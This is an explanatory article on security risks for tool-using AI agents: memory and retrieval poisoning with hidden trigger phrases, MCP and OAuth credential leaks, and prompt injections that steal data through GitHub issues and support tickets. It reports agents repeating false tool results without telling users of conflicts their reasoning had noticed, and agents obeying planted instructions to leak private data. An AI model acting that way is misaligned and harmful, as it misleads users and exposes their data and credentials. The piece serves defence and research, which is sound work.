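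The tool could also return an instruction disguised as a result, such as a forecast followed by a supposed company rule about where to send schedule changes. This is prompt injection, which a filter has at least some chance of catching. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) note in *PoisonedRAG* that earlier studies detected injected instructions with few errors, and they give this as a reason for an attacker to plant false statements instead.

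Either kind of text does more damage if it ends up in the assistant's notes database, as with the earlier false note that the company's depot has moved.

### How often agents repeat false results

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how often agents pass on false results that contain no instructions. They gave 14 models a web search tool, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran calculations. They changed only the part of each result that affected the answer. For example, a search for Germany's chancellor might return pages naming Olaf Scholz, who no longer held the post.

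| Tool | False content in the final answer | The same, when the model could answer correctly without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Calculations | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column is more worrying because the false result replaced an answer the model already had. A model with no recent facts of its own is right to defer to a search engine. Plausibility also mattered. When the search results gave the chancellor's name as "11", or made a similarly unrelated claim, agents repeated it in 12.6% of cases.

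Resistance to hostile instructions does not seem to protect a model against false facts. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rarely followed instructions from poisoned tools in the Dynatrace tests, but on a subset of the search questions they repeated the plausible false answer about half the time. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.6 also repeated it about half the time.

Across the search and calculation tests, agents warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers that contained false content. Yet when two Qwen models gave a false calculation result as their answer, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and often included the correct value.

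The researchers assigned each question a false answer and wrote it into the search results, so an agent that searched again would probably have found the same answer. The tests therefore resemble a malicious search tool more closely than a single false web page.

Instructions to be careful helped a little. Six models repeated false search results in 75.4% of cases with the ordinary prompt, 70.3% when a label marked the results as unreliable, and 70.0% when told to check conflicting results with further tool calls. Telling them to compare results with their own knowledge lowered the rate to 67.6%, but also lowered their accuracy with honest results from 94.2% to 90.9%. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) likewise found only modest gains from sceptical prompts, and points out that an agent that rejects a false result still needs to find a reliable answer elsewhere.

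### How a stored text comes back

In some agents, the model selects what to save in a notes file, while others use memory software that processes every session automatically. A tool's own code can also write directly to a database, as in MalTool's database injection.

The note about the depot has no effect in the database until something brings it back into the context. Some systems load certain files at the start of every session. Others search for relevant entries. When the agent uses those entries to write its answer, this is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

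The search usually works by similarity. The software converts each stored text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with the user's request. It then scores each text, often by cosine similarity:

similarity(q, t) = (q · t) / (‖q‖ ‖t‖)

Here q is the embedding of the request and t is the embedding of the stored text. The score depends on the angle between these two vectors and is highest when they point in the same direction. The software puts the few texts with the highest scores into the context. The formula doesn't take into account whether a text is true or who wrote it. If the developer asks the assistant to plan next week's collections from the depot, the false note will score well because it is about the depot.

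An attacker has to meet two conditions. The software must retrieve the planted text, which Zou and colleagues call the retrieval condition, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it, which they call the generation condition. These can conflict, because a text that merely repeated the user's question would rank near the top but wouldn't supply a false answer. Zou and colleagues met both conditions by joining two passages, one that makes the text resemble the question and one that leads the model to the false answer.

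In a test on a knowledge base of 2,681,468 texts, the attacker added five malicious texts for each targeted question, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of those questions. The attacker could not read the knowledge base or query the model or the retrieval software. The size of the knowledge base offered little protection because the model reads only the highest-ranked texts.

The attacker had to choose the questions in advance and have a way to add texts, for instance by editing Wikipedia pages that the knowledge base copies. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which needs only one planted text per question.

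### A hidden trigger in memory

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to agents that learn from records of past tasks. Each record pairs an earlier request with its solution, and the agent uses the records it retrieves as examples to follow. The attacker inserts a few records, each containing a trigger phrase and a harmful solution. When a user's request contains the phrase, the agent retrieves those records. Otherwise it works normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the attack.

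The difficult part is finding a phrase that reliably retrieves the malicious records. The researchers' program replaced words in a candidate phrase one at a time and kept changes that moved the embeddings of requests containing the phrase farther from those of ordinary requests and closer to each other. The phrase also had to read naturally and lead the model to the harmful action.

Chen and colleagues attacked a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent by adding malicious entries that made up less than 0.1% of the stored data. The agents retrieved these entries in 82% of cases, and 63% of attacks achieved their final aim. The paper's abstract reports an average success rate above 80%, which is closer to the retrieval rate than to the 63% for the whole attack. Performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%.

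These results depend on the strong assumptions that the attacker can write to the agent's memory and that someone will include the trigger in a request. Chen and colleagues also used internal details of the embedding software to find trigger phrases, though those phrases worked with other embedding software too.

### Planting memories without write access

Later attacks get the agent to write the poisoned data itself. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), the attacker is just another user, whose requests the agent saves in its memory and later uses when helping someone else. This works only if users share a memory, so it would not affect the notes database on the developer's laptop.

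*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) followed planted text from one session to the next. The researchers built 486 test cases in online shopping, travel and finance, and ran them on five models in a system similar to OpenClaw. The agent first received the attacker's text and could save it. The researchers then ended the session, deleted the conversation but kept the agent's files and memory, and started a new session with a harmless request.

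On average, the agent saved the text in 77.4% of tests. Saved text entered the later context in 86.3% of cases, and text that entered the context had the intended effect in 64.6%. The whole attack succeeded in 41.9% of tests.

False facts succeeded in 73.6% of tests and attempts to change the agent's actions in 35.5%, but attempts to change its preferences succeeded in only 6.8%. This is probably because the agent already has criteria that compete with a planted preference, but may have nothing that contradicts a planted fact. Text in files that the agent always loads entered every later context, while text that it had to search for entered about half of them.

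Xie and colleagues also tested four detectors built to catch hostile prompts. The detectors flagged between 0% and 14.8% of the attacks during the first session, and between 0.4% and 36.2% when the text came back.

The test favored the attacker by presenting the attacker's text as a request at the start of the session, so the 77.4% does not measure how readily an agent would save something it came across in a tool's result.

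*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) hides most of its attacks in documents and other outside content. In one case, an imported note tells the agent to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries. The researchers then delete the note, and the user asks for a routine summary in a new session. The agent produces a complete summary but still names the wrong recipient.

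The tests covered OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the agent had saved a rule from outside content, it followed the rule in 59% to 76% of later sessions, depending on the agent and model. On average, in 55.7% of the later sessions the agent made the attacker's choice and finished the task with no visible irregularity, so a user checking only whether the work was complete would not have noticed.

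These percentages cover only cases in which the agent saved the rule. The first task also asked the agent to adopt a working convention, and the agent got a second prompt if it saved nothing. The results are therefore better evidence of what agents do with a bad memory than of how often they save one.

### One poisoned result, five memory systems

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to the weather tool's situation in *MemoryDojo*. They added hostile text to a single tool result in the first session, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks, such as handling email or bank payments. The main experiment tested GPT-5.6-Luna with five open-source memory systems on 93 sequences of three to 35 sessions. The researchers also used a stronger model to revise the hostile text over several rounds, as a determined attacker might.

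| Memory system | Later tasks in which the system retrieved the original poison | Sequences with a later successful attack | The same, with revised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora | 86.2% | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Letta | 64.9% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% | 14.5% | 39.8% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% | 24.7% | 30.1% |

A sequence counts as a success if the attack worked in at least one later session. The attack affected a smaller share of individual later tasks, between 8% and 21% with the original text.

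The differences come partly from what each system keeps. Mem0 has a language model extract facts from each session, and it stored some trace of the poison in only 61% of cases, compared with at least 97% for the others. Graphiti stored the poison almost every time, but its searches return short facts about how things are related, and these often didn't include the poison.

Selective storage only partly protects an agent's memory, since *MemPoison* (2026) describes an attack designed to survive it. But some attacks work only if the agent saves text with very few restrictions. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), an earlier attack called Zombie Agents required the agent to save the same text hundreds of times, which removing duplicates would prevent.

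A fuller memory also weakens the attack, because the poisoned data competes with more harmless data. After about 50 harmless conversations, the attack affected at most 5.3% of later tasks with any system and none with Letta. With Memora, however, 45.2% of the sequences still included a successful attack.

*Bad Memory* (2026) tested two agent systems and four models and found that outside content rarely made an agent overwrite its own trusted files, though hostile text already in those files continued to affect later sessions. The results probably differ from MemoryDojo's because an agent that edits its own files can decline to save a suspicious instruction, whereas the memory systems in MemoryDojo process each session automatically once it ends.

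The studies differ most in what they allow the attacker to do:

| Study | What the attacker can do | What else the attack needs |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Add texts to a knowledge base | Questions chosen in advance |
| Chen and colleagues | Insert records into memory | A trigger phrase in the user's request |
| *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* | Send ordinary requests | A memory that several users share |
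| Xie and colleagues | Send text that the agent may save | An agent that receives the text as a request |
| Wang and colleagues | Control a message or document | A task that asks the agent to adopt a convention |
| *MemoryDojo* | Add text to one tool result | Memory software that saves each session |

### Attempts outside research

In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), outside content caused commercial assistants (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models) to save invented memories about the user.

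The clearest evidence of deliberate use comes from marketing. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported many real attempts by companies to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens an assistant with a prompt already filled in. These companies added text to the prompt to influence which sources the assistant would remember and recommend. TechNadu's *Poisoning of AI Buttons for Recommendations Rise as Attackers Hide Instructions* gives Microsoft's count as more than 50 prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

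These are counts of attempts and don't show how many memories changed. The prompts arrived through links that people clicked, so the assistant received them as if the user had typed them. That is closer to the set-up Xie and colleagues tested than to a hostile tool result. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* lists two other routes that Microsoft identified: text hidden in documents, emails or web pages, and prompts that people are persuaded to paste in. The companies' apparent aim was promotion, but a criminal could use the same button to plant a false bank account or support number.

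### What remains after the tool is gone

Suppose the developer becomes suspicious and uninstalls the weather tool. This removes the tool's program and description, but not the note about the depot, which is in the assistant's database. A search for the tool's name might not find the note, because the assistant may have written it in its own words without mentioning the tool.

The false address may also have spread. If the assistant retrieved the note while planning a route, its record of that task could contain the address too, and the memory software could save that record as a new entry. Yang and colleagues measured this kind of copying in MemoryDojo. With A-MEM and the revised hostile text, in 63% of the later tasks where the agent retrieved poison, at least one retrieved entry had acquired it after the first session. In 13%, the poison came only from such entries, so deleting the original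 would not have changed what the agent read.

Waiting does not reliably solve the problem either. In *MemHarmBench*, Claude Code with GPT-5 followed saved rules in 70% of cases immediately after they were saved and in 60% after four unrelated sessions. In longer MemoryDojo sequences that mixed different kinds of work, the attack's effect faded with four of the memory systems. With Letta, the effect stayed at about 15% of tasks after more than 30 sessions, apparently because Letta supplies part of its memory to the model every time.

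Cleaning the assistant's memory would still leave the company's delivery schedule wrong, along with any message already sent to a driver.

### Recording where each memory came from

*The Price of Safety* (2026) groups the defences by whether they act before the agent saves something, when it retrieves a memory, or just before a memory affects a decision. All three work better if the system tracks each entry's provenance, meaning where it came from and what has happened to it since.

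*SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a system that stores four such details with every memory: the agent that created it, the protocol it arrived through, how far the system trusted that agent at the time, and a dated history of changes. If an agent turns out to be hostile, an investigator can find and isolate everything it wrote. In the developer's case, the record would also have to name the tool, because her own assistant wrote the note.

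*Forget to Improve* (2026) reports that planted instructions succeeded in about 80% of tests without provenance and in none with it, whether the attacker had planted two entries or 15. In a test where agents shared memories, provenance reduced the success rate of agent-to-agent poisoning from about 60% to 3%.

The zero needs careful reading because the attack could enter memory only through the checkpoint that the defence controlled, and the defence scored every planted entry below its trust threshold. The checkpoint also lowered the scores of entries that resembled instructions, but the note about the depot would not resemble instructions. Protection weakened when the attacker forged an entry's origin.

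An alternative is to judge an entry by its content, but *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that attackers can exploit this by writing in a confident tone. The paper proposes giving each entry the lower of its content score and its source score, and carrying the source score forward when an agent rewrites or summarises the text. A summary based partly on the weather tool would then be trusted no more than the tool. This prevents an assistant from turning a stranger's claim into a trusted note by rephrasing it, but it can also lower the score of a summary that is mostly sound.

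Provenance, like a signature, identifies the source of data but doesn't show that the data is correct. If a weather tool were compromised, its false forecasts would still have a valid provenance record.

### Separate stores, second sources and rollback

Storing memories separately limits how far poisoned data can spread. Separate stores for each user would block attacks that rely on a shared memory. A system could also keep anything derived from tools in a store that the agent has to search, rather than in files it loads every session. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that this would roughly halve how often planted text returns, though it would not make the text less persuasive when it does.

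Keeping tasks separate makes an assistant less useful, because its value lies partly in connecting them. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) similarly found that the designs that let agents save and retrieve information most freely improve performance on long tasks but also give attackers more openings.

Another defence is to require corroboration. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) split the retrieved texts into groups, have the model answer from each group alone, and combine the answers. One false text can corrupt only its own group's answer, and the other groups' answers can outweigh it. For some questions, the researchers could prove a minimum answer quality as long as the number of malicious texts stayed below a set limit, even if the attacker knew how the defence worked.

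Answering from each group takes extra model calls, and the method needs enough accurate texts to outweigh the false ones. Chen and colleagues argue that it would do little against their attack, which can make every retrieved record malicious. Agreement between texts is also weak evidence if they share a source, as when five notes about the depot's move all came from the weather tool.

If poisoned data gets through anyway, the developer can restore the notes database to a copy from before she installed the tool. This removes the false address and any later copies of it, but also every legitimate note added since then. If she had a complete record of where each entry came from, she could delete only those that derive from the tool. Someone would still have to sort out the missed deliveries by hand, since repairing the database does not undo what people did while they relied on it.

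## How credentials leak when agents log in to services

Malicious code can take credentials from a developer's disk, but credentials can also leak while an agent uses them as intended. Suppose the developer wants her assistant to enter deliveries in the company's online calendar. The calendar service accepts changes only from authenticated users, so the tool needs permission to act for her.

She can give it that authority either by creating an API key on the service's website and handing the key to the tool, or by logging in through OAuth, in which an authorization server issues a limited token after she consents.

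### Static keys

A static key is a string that works for whoever presents it, often until someone cancels it. The developer pastes the key into the host's configuration file, the host passes it to the calendar server at launch, and the server attaches it to each request. If a thief sends the same key, the calendar service can't distinguish the thief's requests from the server's.

OAuth is usually safer, but Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) notes that some services don't support it, so tools for those services require a key. Developers also use static credentials out of habit. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports that almost all of the first sample MCP servers used them, and thousands of developers followed their example.

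Skverer works for Astrix, a company that sells credential management for agents. His team downloaded the README files (the introductory documentation) of 5,205 open-source repositories and had a language model classify the credentials they mentioned. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server. The rest divided as follows:

| Credential mentioned in the README | Share of servers |
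|---|---|
| A static API key or personal access token | 53% |
| OAuth | 8.5% |
| A credential whose type the model could not identify | 26.4% |
| Any of these | About 88% |

A personal access token is a long-lived string tied to one person's account, common on sites such as GitHub. Skverer found that 79% of API keys reached the server through environment variables.

These figures are rough because nobody checked the servers' code. Skverer himself doubts the 88% figure, since the model may have counted servers that mention credentials only in passing. The finding that static keys outnumber OAuth is more reliable, because OAuth's share would rise only to about 35% even if every unidentified credential were OAuth.

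GitGuardian (2026), a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, and 2,117 of those secrets were valid. It partly blames popular setup guides, which often tell users to put keys directly into those files.

The harm a leaked credential can do depends on what it gives access to. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) lists Google API keys as the most common type of valid leaked credential, at 19.2%, and three of the other top five types are keys for web search or data collection. A thief could use many of these keys to run up a bill. The second most common type, at 14%, is the PostgreSQL connection string, which can contain everything needed to log in to a database and read its data.

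Servers also leak keys through their own logs. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) describes a real server that wrote a request's headers, including an access token, to a debug log. The paper notes that such logs may go to a central logging system, where an attacker could find the token and reuse it. Another server printed its key to standard output, the channel a local server uses to send messages to its host.

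### How an OAuth login works

With OAuth, the tool never receives the developer's password. The table shows how the host's client logs in to a remote calendar server, based on the workflow in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

| Step | What happens | Who holds what |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The client contacts the calendar server without a token. The server refuses and directs it to the authorization server's metadata, a file that lists the login page and the token endpoint (the address that issues tokens). | The client has the addresses but no access. |
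| Registration | The client identifies itself and gives a callback address, where the browser should deliver the outcome of the login. | The client and the authorization server both have the client's ID and callback address. |
| Login and consent | The client opens the login page in the browser. The developer logs in and approves the request. | Only the developer and the authorization server have her password. |
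| Callback | The authorization server sends the browser to the callback address with an authorization code, a string that should work only once. | The client has the code. |
| Exchange | The client sends the code to the token endpoint and receives an access token. | The client has the token and presents it to the calendar server with each request. |

Someone who intercepts the code could try to exchange it before the client does. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) prevents this. The client creates a random secret before the login and sends the authorization server only a value derived from it. The client sends the secret itself when it exchanges the code, so an attacker can't exchange the code without the secret. MCP clients need PKCE because they often run on users' machines, where they can't reliably hide a permanent secret.

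Losing the resulting token is usually less harmful than losing a static key, because the token can expire soon and give access to only part of an account. But the calendar server can influence how much access the token gives. Under the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules, a server can list the scopes a request needs, and the client must treat that list as authoritative for that request. If the list is too broad, the developer's best chance to notice is on the consent page.

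### Servers that require no login

The first version of MCP did not require remote servers to authenticate their callers. Zhou and colleagues looked for the consequences by collecting 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected machines and sending each one an MCP greeting. They found 7,973 live servers:

| What the server required from a caller | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
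| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| An OAuth token | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

OAuth is more common here than in Skverer's survey partly because Zhou and colleagues recorded what a caller must present to a remote server, while Skverer mostly recorded what a server, often a local one, needs to access the service behind it.

An open server can do harm without leaking a key, for example by using its owner's credential to query a customer database for anyone who calls. Zhou and colleagues found one such server, meant for a company's internal use, that let any caller query more than 5,000 customer records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. Most of the other open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so the 40.55% figure does not measure how many servers expose something valuable.

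Newer counts vary. Aleinikov (2026) gives 53% of 8,774 remote servers in December in *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)*, though this is a personal blog that uses data from a server directory. In a single July scan, Padilla (2026) found that 106 of 464 servers (23%) let callers use tools without a credential, as reported in *Exposed by Design*.

Padilla's more prominent figure is that 91.8% of 414 audited servers lacked OAuth. Some of these servers used static tokens or keys instead, so fewer than 91.8% were open. The OAuth figure is probably too high for remote servers in general, because the audit excluded servers that answered the first request with an authentication error.

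The same study counted 687 tools that could run commands on the server's machine without access controls. An outsider who could call one might be able to read the server's environment variables, including any keys stored there.

### Flaws in the login

Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. The most common flaw was in client registration. Many authorization servers let unknown clients register themselves, because it isn't possible to list every MCP client in advance. On 114 of the 119 servers, anyone could register a client with any callback address.

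An attacker can exploit this by registering a client with a callback address they control, then sending the developer a login link for that client. The link opens the genuine login page. If she logs in and approves, the authorization server sends the code to the attacker. PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker started the login and knows the secret.

The attack still needs the developer's approval, so its success depends heavily on what the consent page shows her. Cloudflare's *Securing MCP servers* says the page should display the client's name, the scopes and the host that will receive the tokens. Zhou and colleagues found that 72 of the servers they tested did not display the callback address. The consent pages on those servers would give the developer little reason to suspect that she was giving a stranger access.

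Other flaws are more serious in combination. On 81 servers, a client could skip PKCE or use a weak form of it, and 28 did not properly check that the callback address matched the registered one. On a server with both flaws, an attacker could redirect an authorization code and exchange it for a token without knowing any secret.

The tests did not break into real users' accounts, but vendors acknowledged several of the reports, and nine of the vulnerabilities received entries in the public CVE catalogue. The share of flawed logins could be lower among all OAuth servers than among these 119, because all 119 allowed clients to register themselves and the researchers had to leave out 316 servers with strict corporate access controls.

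### The MCP Python SDK flaw

Credentials can also leak through a flaw in the client. MCP's official Python SDK, a library for building MCP programs, handles the OAuth steps for many clients. *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported in September that a malicious server could redirect the OAuth exchange and steal the credentials. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fix the flaw.

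The attack begins at discovery. Suppose the developer connects her assistant to a hostile server advertised as a tool for planning deliveries around her calendar. The server directs the client to metadata that combines the calendar service's real login page with a token endpoint run by the attacker.

The browser opens the genuine page, and the developer logs in. The consent page correctly names her assistant, which did make the request. The calendar service returns a valid code, which the client sends to the attacker's token endpoint. PKCE fails here too, because the client sends its secret along with the code. The attacker can then exchange both at the real endpoint for a token to the developer's calendar.

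After she logs in, the client mistakenly sends the code to a different organisation from the one that issued it, so checking the address bar would not have protected her. Security engineers call this a mix-up attack.

The general weakness was already public. A security researcher who writes as felixbillieres reported it to Anthropic, which closed the report as a duplicate but confirmed that the attack was viable. At the time there was no patch, only an open proposal to make MCP clients check who had issued a code.

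That check relies on the issuer, a web address that identifies an authorization server. The client should accept metadata only if the issuer named in it matches where the metadata came from. The Model Context Protocol currently requires the client to record this validated issuer before opening the login page. When the browser returns with a code, the client compares the recorded issuer with the one in the response.

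The attacker therefore can't write metadata that passes both checks. If the file lists the calendar service's issuer, the client can detect that the file did not come from the calendar service. If it lists the attacker's own issuer, that issuer won't match the one the genuine login page returns, and the client stops before sending the code.

The check doesn't protect a client that accepted the issuer without validating it. MCP also only recommends that authorization servers include their issuer in the response, and without it the client has nothing to compare. Clients could instead use a different callback address for each authorization server, but according to MCP's proposal for the change, this would be burdensome with self-registration and impossible with MCP's preferred form of registration.

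Some programs log in without a user by sending a client ID and a long-term secret directly to the token endpoint. A mix-up there could expose the secret, which is worse than losing a single authorization code. The Model Context Protocol SDK's documentation describes a setting that ties these credentials to a named issuer. If an MCP server leads the client to any other issuer, the login stops. The program's developer has to supply the issuer's name, so installing the new SDK version may not be enough.

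*MCP's Auth Hardening*, from the network security software vendor Tigera, lists six OAuth changes in the July 2026 revision of MCP, including issuer checks and credential binding. Tigera considers all six worthwhile but notes that they only secure how a client authenticates to a server. They do not restrict which requests an agent can make once it has a valid token.

### Passing one token through several services

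The calendar server may need to call other services, such as the calendar provider's interface and a route planner. The easiest way is to forward the token it received from the developer's client. This is called token passthrough, and it is unsafe because an access token normally works for whoever presents it.

If all three services accept the same token, each of them can use it to act as the developer on the other two. An attacker who breaks into the least secure one gets access to all three. The logs would show the developer's token every time, making it hard to tell which service had misused it.

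The remedy is to issue each token for a particular service, called its audience, and have every other service reject it. According to Zhou and colleagues, MCP has required servers to check a token's audience since June 2025. A server that needs to reach another service must obtain a separate token, usually through a second OAuth login. For example, a server for the note-taking service Notion uses one token to recognise the MCP client and another to reach the user's Notion account. Of the 119 servers tested, 81 used a second login.

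The second login can create a confused deputy. Model Context Protocol's security guidance warns about servers that use one client ID with the outside service for all their users. Once a user has approved that ID, the outside service may skip its consent page for later requests, even those from an attacker.

Mondoo's vulnerability database describes a flaw in the GitHub login of FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers. An attacker could start logging in to a legitimate server, then persuade someone who had used that server before to open the unfinished login link. GitHub recognised the server and skipped the consent page. The server didn't check that the browser finishing the login was the one that had given consent, so it passed the victim's authorization to the attacker's client.

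Clients may also forward credentials by accident. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* lists another 2026 flaw, in which the Python SDK followed redirects from an MCP server to any other host. If the client was configured to send an API key in a custom header, it also sent the key to the new host. Audience checks do not help with an ordinary static key, which works wherever the service accepts it.

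### Platforms that hold many users' credentials

Using separate tokens limits what each token can do, but a remote server then has to store one for every user. A platform that runs many agents or servers may store credentials for many services and customers, so a single break-in can expose all of them. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* cites Microsoft Security Copilot, whose customers provide passwords, API keys or OAuth client secrets for other companies' security products, which Microsoft stores on its servers.

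ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports the clearest documented case of this kind of exposure. The security company OX Security examined applications that let users add a local MCP server by entering the command that starts it. The applications ran whatever command the user entered, even if no MCP server started and the user saw an error. OX says it ran commands on six live services with paying customers. It says an attacker could reach data this way, including API keys, databases and chat histories, but the article does not mention any criminal use.

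OX traced the problem to Anthropic's original MCP code. Anthropic said the behaviour was expected and not a valid vulnerability, because the user must give explicit permission. That is reasonable on a laptop, where the person who approves the command owns the machine. But on a shared platform, a customer may enter a command that runs on the company's machine, next to other customers' data. The platform's developers could have prevented this by isolating customers, but OX argues that thousands of developers cannot be expected to discover the danger on their own.

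Hosted servers can also expose the machine's own credentials. Cloud providers run an internal metadata service that can give a machine temporary credentials and normally can't be reached from outside. If a server's tool fetches any web address a caller provides, the caller may be able to make it query that service. Padilla's audit flagged this type of weakness on 29 of the 414 servers. The evidence was sometimes indirect. One server took 11.9 seconds to respond instead of the usual 0.3, which suggests that it tried to reach the metadata service but doesn't show that it returned a credential.

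### What a stolen key allows

An agent's own account is also worth stealing. In a laboratory test, the security company Darktrace examined what an attacker could do with a developer's Claude credentials after breaking into her machine. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* describes how the researchers used the account's memory feature to send Claude Code written instructions and collect the results.

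On a simulated company network, the agent needed only nine orders to steal a 1 GB file. It found a password on a poorly protected file server, worked out which employee's account it opened, used that account to download the file, and uploaded the file to storage on Anthropic's platform. All traffic between the attacker and the agent went through Anthropic's usual address, so it looked like the traffic of a coding agent at work.

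The attacker in this test already controlled the developer's machine and could have used conventional malware instead. The stolen key mainly gave them a capable assistant and a way to hide the traffic. The technique did not involve a vulnerability in Claude's platform, and Darktrace had not seen it in real attacks. The researchers had turned off Claude Code's permission requests, so nobody had to approve the agent's actions.

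A standard API key could reach the memory feature, but OAuth credentials could not. An attacker who hijacked an OAuth session, which Darktrace considers harder, would have needed another way to send the orders. Darktrace has not reproduced the attack on other companies' platforms, though it notes that OpenAI has a similar file-upload service. The harm a thief can do with a stolen AI platform key therefore depends partly on which other services the provider lets that key access.

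## Sound tools called by a tricked agent

An attacker who tricks the developer's assistant can use her credentials without stealing them. The assistant can already open her files, change her calendar and send data to the web. If it follows an instruction that the attacker has planted in a web page or a support ticket, it can do serious harm even with sound tools and valid tokens.

### Hardy's compiler

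The term "confused deputy" comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes a fault at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, and name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so it could record usage statistics there, and the same directory held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file for debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler had permission to write there.

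The user presumably had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler drawing authority from both the user who ran it and its own permission to write to the system directory. The compiler had no way to specify to the operating system which authority it was using for a particular write. Blocking the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and blocking the whole directory would have stopped people with a legitimate reason to write there.

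An agent can misuse its authority in much the same way. When the developer's assistant calls the calendar service, the service checks the access token, which is valid because she approved it. The service cannot check whether the call came from her request or from a sentence on a page the assistant has just read.

Google has given a similar reason for changing how agents connect to Workspace, its office software. In a November 2026 announcement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods*, Google described the older interfaces as suited to apps "where a valid OAuth token implied user intent". From February 2027, agents will have to use Google's MCP servers or command-line tool. The MCP servers prompt a person to confirm sensitive actions.

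Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would hand the compiler a capability for her own output file, and the compiler could not use it to reach the bills. This works because separate parts of the compiler's code write the statistics and the debugging output. A language model has no such separation between the developer's request and the planted sentence, so it may use the developer's authority to do what the stranger wants.

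### A theft in which every tool works

Suppose the developer asks her assistant to summarise the page about delivery routes, and the page contains an instruction to collect the project's settings and send them to a certain address. If the model obeys, the theft goes like this:

| What happens | Why the tools and permissions allow it |
|---|---|
| The web request tool fetches the page | The developer asked for it |
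| The model calls the file reader to open .env | The assistant runs under her account, which can read the file |
| The file reader returns the cloud key, which enters the context | Returning a file's contents is its job |
| The model sends the key to the attacker's address with the web request tool | Sending data to web addresses is one of the tool's functions |
| The model summarises the page | This is the answer the developer wanted |

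Reviewing both tools' code would reveal nothing wrong, and pinning or signing them would not help because neither tool has changed. The developer could still stop the theft if the host required her approval for the file read or the outgoing request, but she would have to notice that summarizing a web page needs neither.

### The GitHub issue

In May 2025, researchers demonstrated this kind of theft on GitHub, which stores code in public and private repositories. Anyone can normally file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private ones. The researchers filed an issue containing instructions for an agent on the game's repository. The user then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus and connected to GitHub's official MCP server, to look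 at the game's open issues.

The agent read the planted issue, retrieved information from the private repositories and put it into a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public one, where anyone could read it. The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

GitHub's server did what the agent requested, with access the user had granted. Invariant Labs therefore concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server, and recommended limiting each agent session to one repository. That limit would have prevented this theft, but it would also block legitimate work across repositories. A planted issue could still lead the agent to damage the repository where the attacker filed it.

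By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call. A user who read the pull request before approving it would have seen the private information, but many users choose to allow every call.

The report documents a successful attack and gives no failure rate. Invariant, which sold security tools for agents, claimed that the weakness affects any agent using the server, whatever the model, but it demonstrated the attack with only one model. Any agent with the same access could leak the data if it obeyed the instructions in the issue, but models differ in how often they would obey them.

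### The Supabase support ticket

A similar attack can expose credentials. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) quotes a scenario that the security company General Analysis described in mid-2025. It involves Supabase, a database service whose MCP server lets agents query a project's data. A company stores its customers' support messages in the same database as a private table of integration tokens, which are credentials for connecting to other services. An attacker files a support ticket containing instructions for an agent. When a developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets, its agent follows those instructions. It reads the token table and adds the contents to the ticket as a new message, which the attacker can read.

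The attacker only has to file a ticket. The agent does the reading and writing, so the attacker needs no access to the developer's laptop and no account on the database.

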